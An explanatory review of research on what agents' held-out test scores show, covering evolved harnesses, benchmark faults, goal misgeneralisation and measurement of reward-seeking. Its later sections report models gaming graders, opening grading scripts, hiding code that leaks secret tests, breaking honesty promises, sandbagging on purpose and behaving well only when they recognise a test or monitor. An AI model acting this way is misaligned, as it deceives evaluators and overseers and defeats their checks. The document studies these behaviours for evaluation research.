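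Edits to the skills suggest how the gains were lost. One instruction was to create a summary file when the task required one, and an edit changed it to always create the file. Success rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 on the test tasks. An earlier edit from the same run, which added general checks on the output, raised the test score by 10 points but the training score by only 2.5, so choosing between the two by training score would have favoured the harmful edit.

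Piao and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the skills by reading them. Its ranking of finished skills agreed with the test results in 86% of pairs, but it was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. They propose a method that learns how to write skills and then writes a fresh one for each task, so details from one task can't carry over to the next. It had the best test score on all six benchmarks, but unlike the other methods, it could also check its output and retry once, so the source of its advantage is unclear.

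Agents that learn only from failure seem to generalise even less well. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a stream of tasks that it had already failed three times. The agent could update its memory, skills or harness only after failing again, and it never saw the grader's verdict. After each update it retried the task, and the researchers periodically tested it on a fixed set of new tasks.

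The agents solved some of the tasks they had failed, but their success on new tasks rose little and sometimes fell. Extending the stream to 800 tasks didn't change this pattern. Some of the success on previously failed tasks may be luck. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task has a 51% chance of failing it three times in a row, and it may then succeed later without having learned anything.

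One cause was that agents often blamed the wrong step or turned a specific observation into a general rule. But even a lesson that is correct about one task can be useless for another. In four of five comparisons, agents given only lessons that Zhao and colleagues had checked by hand scored no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons.

Agents that learned from successful attempts improved clearly more on new tasks than agents that learned from failures, even when the latter also saw the grader's feedback. However, the successes came from tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts, so the two groups learned from different tasks as well as different outcomes.

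### Held-out scores that kept rising

In other experiments, performance on new tasks improved throughout the search. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) evolved complete agent programs for two benchmarks: DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, and PaperFindingBench, where the agent must find scientific papers that match a description. The search used 100 DS-1000 problems for training, with 900 held out, and 66 PaperFindingBench problems, with 267 held out.

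Each round drew a fresh random batch of about a fifth of the training problems and ran three agents on it: the previous winner, a newly written agent and another high-ranking one. Their relative results updated their Elo ratings, a system used to rank chess players, and the search returned the agent with the highest rating at the end, so an agent had to win on several batches. The editor was also told repeatedly that the goal was success on unseen problems.

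Borthwick measured four runs at five points, from the starting agent to the final one, and the held-out score rose at every step in all four. The agents' cost per problem also rose at every step, so some of the improvement probably came from more or better model calls. But higher spending doesn't explain the whole result, because the best agent for PaperFindingBench scored 0.501 at $0.232 per query, while the best competing system scored 0.433 at $0.355.

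Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used a different safeguard. Each of five rounds used 60 tasks that no earlier round had used, 12 from each of five benchmarks covering work such as programming, office documents and banking support. The model solved the tasks, read the records and rewrote its own harness. With no validation gate, the search accepted any new version that ran properly and stayed within a limit on added lines.

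| Model | Change on held-out tasks, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 | 1.4 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 | 1.5 to 8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 | −2.0 to 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

The search with GPT-5.6 Luna went wrong because a change to how the harness shortens long conversations allowed it to delete a user's request. When this happened, the model kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. The editor mistook these longer runs for pointless repetition and deleted even more of the conversation.

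A gate might have stopped this, but one based on 60 tasks with one attempt each would have been unreliable. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of up to nine points, as large as the loss itself.

Xu also tested the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on five benchmarks that the search had not used. The average score rose by 12.5 points, but most of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness often crashed on that benchmark because it passed very long search results to the model, and the evolved harness shortened them. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero.

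### What may explain the disagreement

The studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Borthwick's results show that the search did not start to harm held-out performance, but not that the whole training gain carried over, because a held-out score can keep rising while the training score rises faster. Piao and colleagues also found that most skills with a training gain had some gain on test tasks.

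The quality of the starting agent probably explains much of the remaining difference. Xu began with a 49-line program that had no limit on the length of a command's output, and Borthwick began with agents that made one or two calls to a cheap model. Such basic faults affect many tasks, so fixing them also helps on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues began with a good hand-written skill and found almost no average gain. In some runs they started from a three-word skill instead, and two optimisers gained 18 and 19 points on the test tasks of one benchmark, but this only brought them level with the runs that had started from the hand-written skill. On another benchmark, the optimisers gained nothing.

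The studies also differed in how often they reused training tasks. Xu used each task once, while Borthwick's runs made roughly six to nine attempts per training problem, spread over several agents and batches. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi allowed about 17 attempts per task on only 12 tasks. An editor can gain more by writing rules for individual tasks when a small set of tasks is reused more often. Xu reports that such rules accumulated in early runs without the limit on added lines.

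Model strength may also matter, because the editor has to distinguish a general fault from a quirk of one task. In Xu's experiment, the stronger model of each family gained more. Telling the editor to aim for unseen tasks is apparently not enough, since GPT-5.6 Luna received that instruction too.

These explanations are tentative because the studies differ in models, tasks and budgets, and neither Borthwick nor Xu tested each safeguard separately. Xu, for example, didn't compare searching on the mixture of five benchmarks with searching on one benchmark at a time.

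Whether search is worthwhile may also depend on the kind of task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared evolved harnesses with simpler ways of using the same budget. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, evolution on Terminal-Bench 2.1 gained little on held-out tasks and did no better than running the original agent more times. On long games, evolution beat a simpler search by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another. Such games leave a lot of room for improvement and give detailed feedback throughout.

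### Faults that both halves of a benchmark share

Splitting a benchmark into training and test tasks can't correct a fault that affects both sets. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of programming agents, contains 500 bugs from public Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its repair. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

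The two faults can distort scores in opposite directions. Suppose an agent can correctly repair 70 of 100 bugs, but the tests for 20 of the 100 accept only solutions that match some detail the description never mentions. If the agent does equally well on both kinds of bug and never guesses the detail, it scores 56%. Another agent with the same ability has seen the original repairs for ten of those 20 bugs and can reproduce them, so it scores 66%. If the benchmark is split at random, both faults will be about equally common in each half. The second agent will then lead by about ten points on both the training and test tasks, so researchers who compare the two sets of scores will not detect either fault.

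A search could raise an agent's score by fitting the agent to details of the benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes a related case in ALFWorld, where evolved harnesses improved by similar amounts on the search tasks and the test tasks. Some of the improvement came from knowledge of the benchmark that a stronger model had written into the harness as fixed recipes. The recipes relied on matching exact strings of text, so small changes in unfamiliar tasks could break them. Extra model calls can also raise scores on both sets of tasks, so a fair comparison needs a fixed budget as well as separate test tasks.

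Piao and colleagues were still using SWE-bench Verified in September 2026. They took their training and test tasks from different software projects, and tested the same model with and without each skill. Anything the model had memorised was available in both conditions, so the difference between the two scores is more trustworthy than either score alone. Faulty tests could still hide a real gain or reward a lucky match.

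Newer tasks reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers. *VERSE* tests its agents on 108 programming tasks released in March 2026 and another 107 released in July, all newer than any task in its other sets. New tasks can still have bad tests, so someone has to check the tests separately. Designers can also repair a known weakness before the search begins. For instance, the judge in PaperFindingBench doesn't check that an agent's quotations from a paper are real, so Borthwick made the harness discard any that didn't match the paper word for word.

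### How different the held-out tasks must be

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues had already argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that the right test set depends on how general an agent is claimed to be, and they distinguished four levels of generality.

| Claim about the agent | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| It works on one task under fixed conditions | New examples from the same distribution |
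| It works on one task as conditions change | Examples from a shifted distribution |
| It works on many tasks in one domain | Whole tasks |
| It works across domains | Whole domains |

One of their examples came from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. A leading agent had a built-in rule that found a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the site's address. The rule would work on any new question about the same site, so testing on held-out questions would not expose it, but changing the site's addresses would.

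By this standard, the 2026 studies support claims of different breadth. Borthwick tested on held-out problems from the same benchmarks, and so does not claim that the agents work on other tasks. Piao and colleagues tested on medical questions from specialties that were absent from training. All six existing methods improved on these questions, which is evidence for a somewhat wider claim, though still one about medical questions.

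Tests on whole new benchmarks have been less encouraging. In Xu's tests on five unseen benchmarks, most of the gain came from one. Zhou and colleagues tested six learned skills on a different benchmark from the one the skills had evolved on, and five of them scored 2.5 to 9.3 points lower than the original hand-written skill.

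## What a high test score leaves open about what was learned

Even a test on entirely new domains establishes only how often an agent succeeds in them. People usually want to conclude something about the agent itself, such as that a controller estimates velocities or that a language model tries to do what its users want. The reasoning normally runs like this:

1. The agent scores high on cases it has not met before.
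2. Those cases represent the situations in which people will use it.
3. Only an agent with ability X could score so high on them.
4. So the agent has ability X.

Re-evaluating the agent and using a large enough sample can show that the score is real, and testing on well-chosen held-out cases can show that it applies to actual use. Neither shows that the agent needed ability X to get the score. That assumption is the easiest to leave unchecked, because every number in an ordinary test report can be correct even if the assumption is false.

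Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. For ability X and a rival strategy that works without it,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | X) / P(result | rival)

If both strategies keep the poles up from the same 90% of new starts, the fraction at the end equals one, so testing a thousand starts does not change the odds.

### Poles that stay up by wiggling

Designers withheld velocities from pole-balancing controllers so that the controllers would need memory to succeed. But Gruau and colleagues studied how such controllers behaved and concluded that a network could balance a single pole without learning to compute velocity. Stanley and Miikkulainen explain that, with two poles, a controller could also succeed without the velocities by jerking the cart rapidly back and forth. Testing from new starting states may not reveal this, since the same motion may work from many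 of them.

Gruau and colleagues therefore wrote a fitness function that penalises the wiggling:

F = 0.1 × f₁ + 0.9 × f₂

Here f₁ is t/1,000, where t is the number of steps for which the poles stay up, out of 1,000. The other part, f₂, is zero if t is below 100. Otherwise it is 0.75 divided by the sum, over roughly the last 100 steps, of

|x| + |ẋ| + |θ| + |θ̇|

where x is the cart's position, θ is the long pole's angle, and the dots mark their velocities. Suppose two controllers both last all 1,000 steps. For a calm one, the four values add up to 0.01 in a typical step, so the sum is about 1 and F is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775. For a wiggling one they add up to 0.5, so the sum is about 50 and F is only 0.114. Counting steps alone would have ranked the two equal.

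Gruau and colleagues write that the new function forces the network to compute the velocity, and Stanley and Miikkulainen repeat the claim. But the penalty applies to movement of the cart and the long pole. It rules out one known alternative to computing velocity and doesn't show that there are no others. A direct check would give the controller the same current reading after two different histories, one with the pole falling and one with it swinging back up. A controller without memory must apply the same force both times.

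The check also requires a clear idea of what "computing the velocity" means. Suppose a network's force depends on the present angle θ₂ and the previous one θ₁, with weights a and b. Then

aθ₂ + bθ₁ = (a + b)θ₂ − b(θ₂ − θ₁)

The difference θ₂ − θ₁ is the average angular velocity multiplied by the 0.02 seconds between readings. This network responds to velocity, though none of its units has to store a value for it. Whether it can estimate velocity depends on whether that means responding to velocity or storing a value for it.

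### A racing car that never finished a lap

In other cases, the scoring rule has a loophole. In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*, Togelius and Lucas placed five aim points around a track. A car's fitness was the number of points it reached in the right order within 500 time steps, plus partial credit for progress towards the next one. One type of controller was a neural network that received the car's position, velocity, speed and orientation. Most of its runs ended with a fitness of about 3, but at least one exceeded 6.

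None of these cars got round the track properly, although at five points per lap a fitness of 6 should mean more than a full lap. The fittest car drove into the walled box in the middle, where it came close enough to the aim points on the left to gain credit without going around the box's left wall.

This was a training score on a single track, and the experiment didn't include a held-out test of that car. New starting positions might not have revealed the problem anyway, because the same faulty rule would have scored those episodes too. But varying the starts did help with a different exploit. Some controllers whose only input was the time learned to accelerate into the walls at the right angle and speed, and bounced a little more than halfway round the track. When Togelius and Lucas randomised the starts during evolution, no controller learned to do this.

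A tester can look for a loophole by watching the agent or by adding a measurement that the fitness function doesn't use. For this track, counting how often the car crossed a line on each side of the box would have been enough.

### Models with equal scores that fail differently

The same training procedure can also produce rival strategies. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied models for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs and signs of disease in medical images. They trained the same kind of model several times, changing only details such as the random seed. The models had nearly equal scores on held-out data from the training distribution, but their scores diverged on stress tests, such as corrupted photographs or eye images from a type of camera not used in training.

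D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training data and the held-out score don't determine which of several different models the procedure will produce. These models were classifiers, but the same problem can arise when choosing an agent. Suppose ten controllers all succeed from 95% of ordinary new starts, but on a slippery track five succeed from 90% and five from 40%. An engineer who picks one by its ordinary score has an even chance of getting one of the weaker five. A report of the training method's average success rate on slippery tracks would give 65%, which is not close to the rate of any of the ten controllers.

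### Moving the coin

Testers can tell strategies apart by listing those that could have produced the score, then building test cases in which they would lead to different behaviour. The best-known example uses CoinRun, the platform game in which Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. At least three strategies would explain this, and they would lead to different behaviour in altered levels.

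| Strategy | Coin at the right end | Coin elsewhere | A similar wall elsewhere, no coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Reaches the coin | Goes to the coin | No clear prediction |
| Keep moving right | Reaches the coin | Passes the coin | Passes the wall if it can |
| Go to the wall | Reaches the coin | Passes the coin | Stops at the wall |

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Their further experiments suggested that the agent had learned to move right rather than to move to the wall.

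An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible. Even their agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

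A few levels of this kind can be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose an agent that pursues the coin would get it in 90% of the altered levels, and one that ignores it would get it in 55%. If the agent under test gets 12 coins in 20 levels, that result is about 450 times more likely if it ignores the coin than if it pursues it. Levels in which the direct route can't touch the coin would distinguish the two kinds of agent in even fewer trials. Whether an agent goes back for the coin is also informative. In the 2023 experiment, an agent that had continued to learn in the altered levels, without receiving any rewards there, went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

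Langosco and colleagues found similar confusions in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. This wasn't clearly a mistake, because nothing in training had established whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it always made sense to collect every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents still tended to gather all of them before opening the remaining chests.

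More varied training can prevent these errors if it varies the right thing. The CoinRun levels already differed greatly in layout, which taught the agents to run and jump well but gave them no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand side. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. But how much variation is needed depends on the game. In a maze where the goal was always near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents continued to rely on its location until the region containing it was quite large.

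### When the grader and the user disagree

A language model can solve every programming task in a test because it tries to help the user or because it tries to get a high score from the grader, the automatic process that marks its answers. If the grader rewards what the user wants, both kinds of model give the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

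They chose matters of style with no correct answer, such as whether to build a list in Python with an ordinary loop or a compact expression called a comprehension. The experiment went as follows:

1. Describe two opposite fictional worlds. In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. Have a language model turn each description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what the grader and users prefer but never how AI models respond, so that the model can't simply copy a described behaviour.
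3. Train one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and compare how often they use comprehensions.

If a copy follows the grader in both worlds, its style reverses when the grader's preference does. Højmark and colleagues measure the reversal as

Δ = logit(rate when the grader prefers comprehensions) − logit(rate when users prefer them)

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

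The documents have to describe both preferences at once. In an earlier version, each set described only one authority, and the results were misleading. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, and adopted them because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply. Similarly, a model that adopts the grader's style might only be guessing that users like it too.

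To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please one authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it was trained to please. They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. Their preferences between other pairs of authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. This result counts against the explanation that later versions just respond more strongly to any document.

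In another experiment, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The last column gives the ratio between the odds of a broken promise under the two sets of documents.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader rewards completion | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Odds ratio |
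|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The drop to 9% is therefore more informative, because it suggests this version was honest mainly when it expected honesty to score well. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

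These results apply to a research run without safety training and to coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect by comparing versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, because the two models and their training differ in many ways.

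A model may also produce a null result because it doesn't recall what its grader prefers and so can't act on it, even if it tends to pursue high scores. Højmark and colleagues found that in some environments their models rarely recalled the implanted facts while working.

### Why more varied training may not settle the goal

The remedy for CoinRun was to add training levels that separated the coin from the right-hand side. Højmark and colleagues argue that a similar remedy may not work against reward-seeking. The grader decides the reward in every training task, so a model that correctly predicts the grader always scores at least as well as one that follows the designers' intentions, and scores better if the grader has faults.

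*Physics of RL*, a post on an online forum, hypothesises that more variety may even make reward-seeking more likely, because seeking reward can work across many environments.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, divided evenly among the tasks. A rule that works on only one task can improve in up to 1,000 attempts if there are ten tasks, but in at most two if there are 5,000. General strategies such as "work out what the grader will check" and "work out what the user wants" can improve in all 10,000 attempts in either case. Variety in the tasks therefore favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't favour either of these two over the other.

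Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make some traits more common. One way to calculate the spread of a trait is the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, when offspring have the same trait as their parents,

change in the trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

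Suppose half of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and those attempts succeed 80% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time. If attempts multiply in proportion to their success, the share with such reasoning rises from 50% to about 57%. The increase equals the covariance between such reasoning and reward, 0.05, divided by the average reward, 0.7.

This calculation doesn't require the trait to cause the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small simulated policy with the same reward rule in every condition, but varied how common an unrewarded trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. An agent can therefore acquire a habit that its designers never rewarded and that doesn't show in its score.

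*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study the effect of variety in training environments. Each attempt in the model uses either reward-seeking or task-specific skills. In a single environment, reward-seeking could win if it started with an advantage or improved faster. With more environments, it could win from a much lower starting frequency, provided that learning about reward-seeking in one environment carried over well enough to others.

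The post's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeking model with that task. A reader also objected that if seeking reward uses resources and still depends on the local skills, a model might do better by improving those skills instead. The post proposes several experiments with small language models that could measure these quantities.

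A model could also have learned a goal other than reward-seeking or the intended one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible mainly because it is a simple goal that needs little extra reasoning, and that the same assumptions make a range of related motives plausible. Testers can only compare the strategies they have thought of, so ruling out reward-seeking doesn't establish that a model has the intended goal.

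### Looking inside the agent

Researchers can also examine how the agent produces its behaviour, instead of designing more behavioural tests, for example by removing a part and seeing what fails. Engineers could cut the looped connections that give a pole-balancing network its memory. If the poles then fall, the controller needed those connections, but it may have used them to keep up a rhythm rather than to estimate velocity. The cut may also have disrupted the rest of the network by sending it signals it had never received. If the poles stay up, the controller didn't need the connections in those episodes, although it might in harder ones.

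Researchers can also read the activity of the network's units, often by training a simple program called a probe to predict some quantity from it. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. For example, if one unit stores the current angle and another the previous one, a probe can subtract them and recover the velocity perfectly, even if the network never computes it.

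Changing the activity gives stronger evidence. If engineers alter the stored angle so that the pole seems to be falling faster, and the controller pushes correspondingly harder, the stored value affects its actions as an estimate of velocity should. Højmark and colleagues describe a similar result from Anthropic for its model Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in, and this distinction grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When the researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore influenced the model's behaviour, though it may also carry information that the label "grader" leaves out.

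Different parts of an agent can reflect different goals. The agents trained by Langosco and colleagues had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward during training. In CoinRun, the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value a particular location, so someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

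Swapping parts between a trained and an untrained model can show where an improvement came from. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) applied this method to language models that answer questions by searching for information. Reinforcement learning had raised their scores by up to 32 percentage points. To test whether the models had learned to write better searches, Selvendran divided the work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query and extracting the final answer. The study then tested all 16 ways of assigning these roles to the trained and untrained models.

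A smaller example with two roles shows how to divide the credit.

| Roles given to the trained model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Writing queries | 22% |
| Extracting answers | 35% |
| Both | 40% |

Better queries add 2 points if they come first and 5 if they come after better extraction, for an average of 3.5. Better extraction adds 15 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes after better queries, for an average of 16.5. These averages are called Shapley values, and they always add up to the total gain, here 20 points.

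In Selvendran's experiments, writing queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in those that already gave well-formatted answers. The method shows where a gain arises but not how the trained model achieves it. A mixed agent may also reach situations that neither model would reach alone.

Networks can differ internally without differing in ability. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025), networks learned to make decisions from ambiguous signals. Those trained by reinforcement learning often developed internal rhythms that never exactly repeated, while those trained on labelled examples mostly settled into a steady state. Both kinds could reach high accuracy. Finding out whether the difference matters to a user would require using it to predict a situation in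 which the two kinds of network behave differently, then testing that prediction.

### When a low score hides an ability

Moving the coin can also lead to the opposite mistake. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles on its way to the end of the new levels, but someone who saw only its low reward might think it couldn't handle those levels.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that has lost its skill from one that skilfully pursues something else. Let τ be the sequence of states and actions in an episode. They compare two probabilities:

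- p_agt(τ) is the probability of that sequence for an agent pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals
- p_dev(τ) is its probability under a policy with no particular goal, averaged over such policies

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralisation as occurring when the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. The paper calculates both in a small grid world, but the calculation is impractical for a realistic agent. In CoinRun, it instead counts two kinds of failure separately: getting stuck or dying, and reaching the end without the coin.

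An agent can also have an ability that the score doesn't measure. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to forage in a simulated world, where the agents had to explore and remember patches of food. Using methods borrowed from neuroscience, the researchers found structured exploration, memory for several features of each patch and an implicit form of planning, none of which the rewards alone would have shown.

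Sometimes a model fails because of a problem outside it. In Xu's tests on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.6 Sol could already answer most of the questions, but its original harness often crashed before it did.

Successes and failures therefore differ as evidence of ability. If a task is too hard to solve by luck and the answer hasn't leaked, one success shows that the agent can do it. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts show, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is below about 3% under the conditions of the test, but they don't rule out a higher rate with clearer instructions, more time or better tools.

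Before claiming that a model lacks an ability, testers should try to bring it out by changing those conditions. They can also train the model briefly on a few examples. If twenty examples raise its score from 0% to 80% on different tasks of the same kind, it probably had most of the ability already. But the examples may have taught it something, so testers should give the same training to a comparable model that they have good reason to think lacks the ability.

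A capable model may also do badly on purpose. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos says the model once obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, explaining that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Although this is a single incident, it means that a low score from such a model can't be treated as an upper limit on what it can do.

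### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested weakens the assumption that test cases represent real use, because being a test is itself a feature that sets them apart. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in

(1 − 0.9) × 20% = 2%

of their cases. Running ten thousand more of the same tests would only give them a more precise estimate of 2%.

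Højmark and colleagues published examples of models recognising that they were being tested. In one, gpt-5.5 identified a conflict between the grader's preferences and the user's as a test, and wrote its code in the user's style. The researchers selected these examples by hand, so the examples show that recognition happens but not how often. The possibility of recognition was also one of their reasons for implanting beliefs through training documents instead of stating them in the instructions, where a model might notice the test and act on what the evaluator seemed to want.

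A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it has noticed a grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of attempts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of attempts involved such an action without the reasoning mentioning graders. In another model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

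Some agents look for the grader. Early and late versions of o3 searched for or opened grading scripts in up to a third of attempts on some tests. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put hidden code revealing information about the secret tests into its intermediate submissions. Its rate of detected cheating was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

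A model's awareness of its graders can also interfere with attempts to correct it. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. One possible reason is that the model learns what graders check in particular settings and changes little elsewhere.

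Making tests more realistic should help, but a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Testers with access to the model's internals can suppress its representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. A large change would be good evidence that the original score depended on the model recognising the test. If nothing changes, they may have suppressed the wrong representation.

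Testers can also monitor the model in real use, where the cases are the ones they care about. However, Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader, and a model that has information about the monitor may behave well only where it predicts that its behaviour will be checked.
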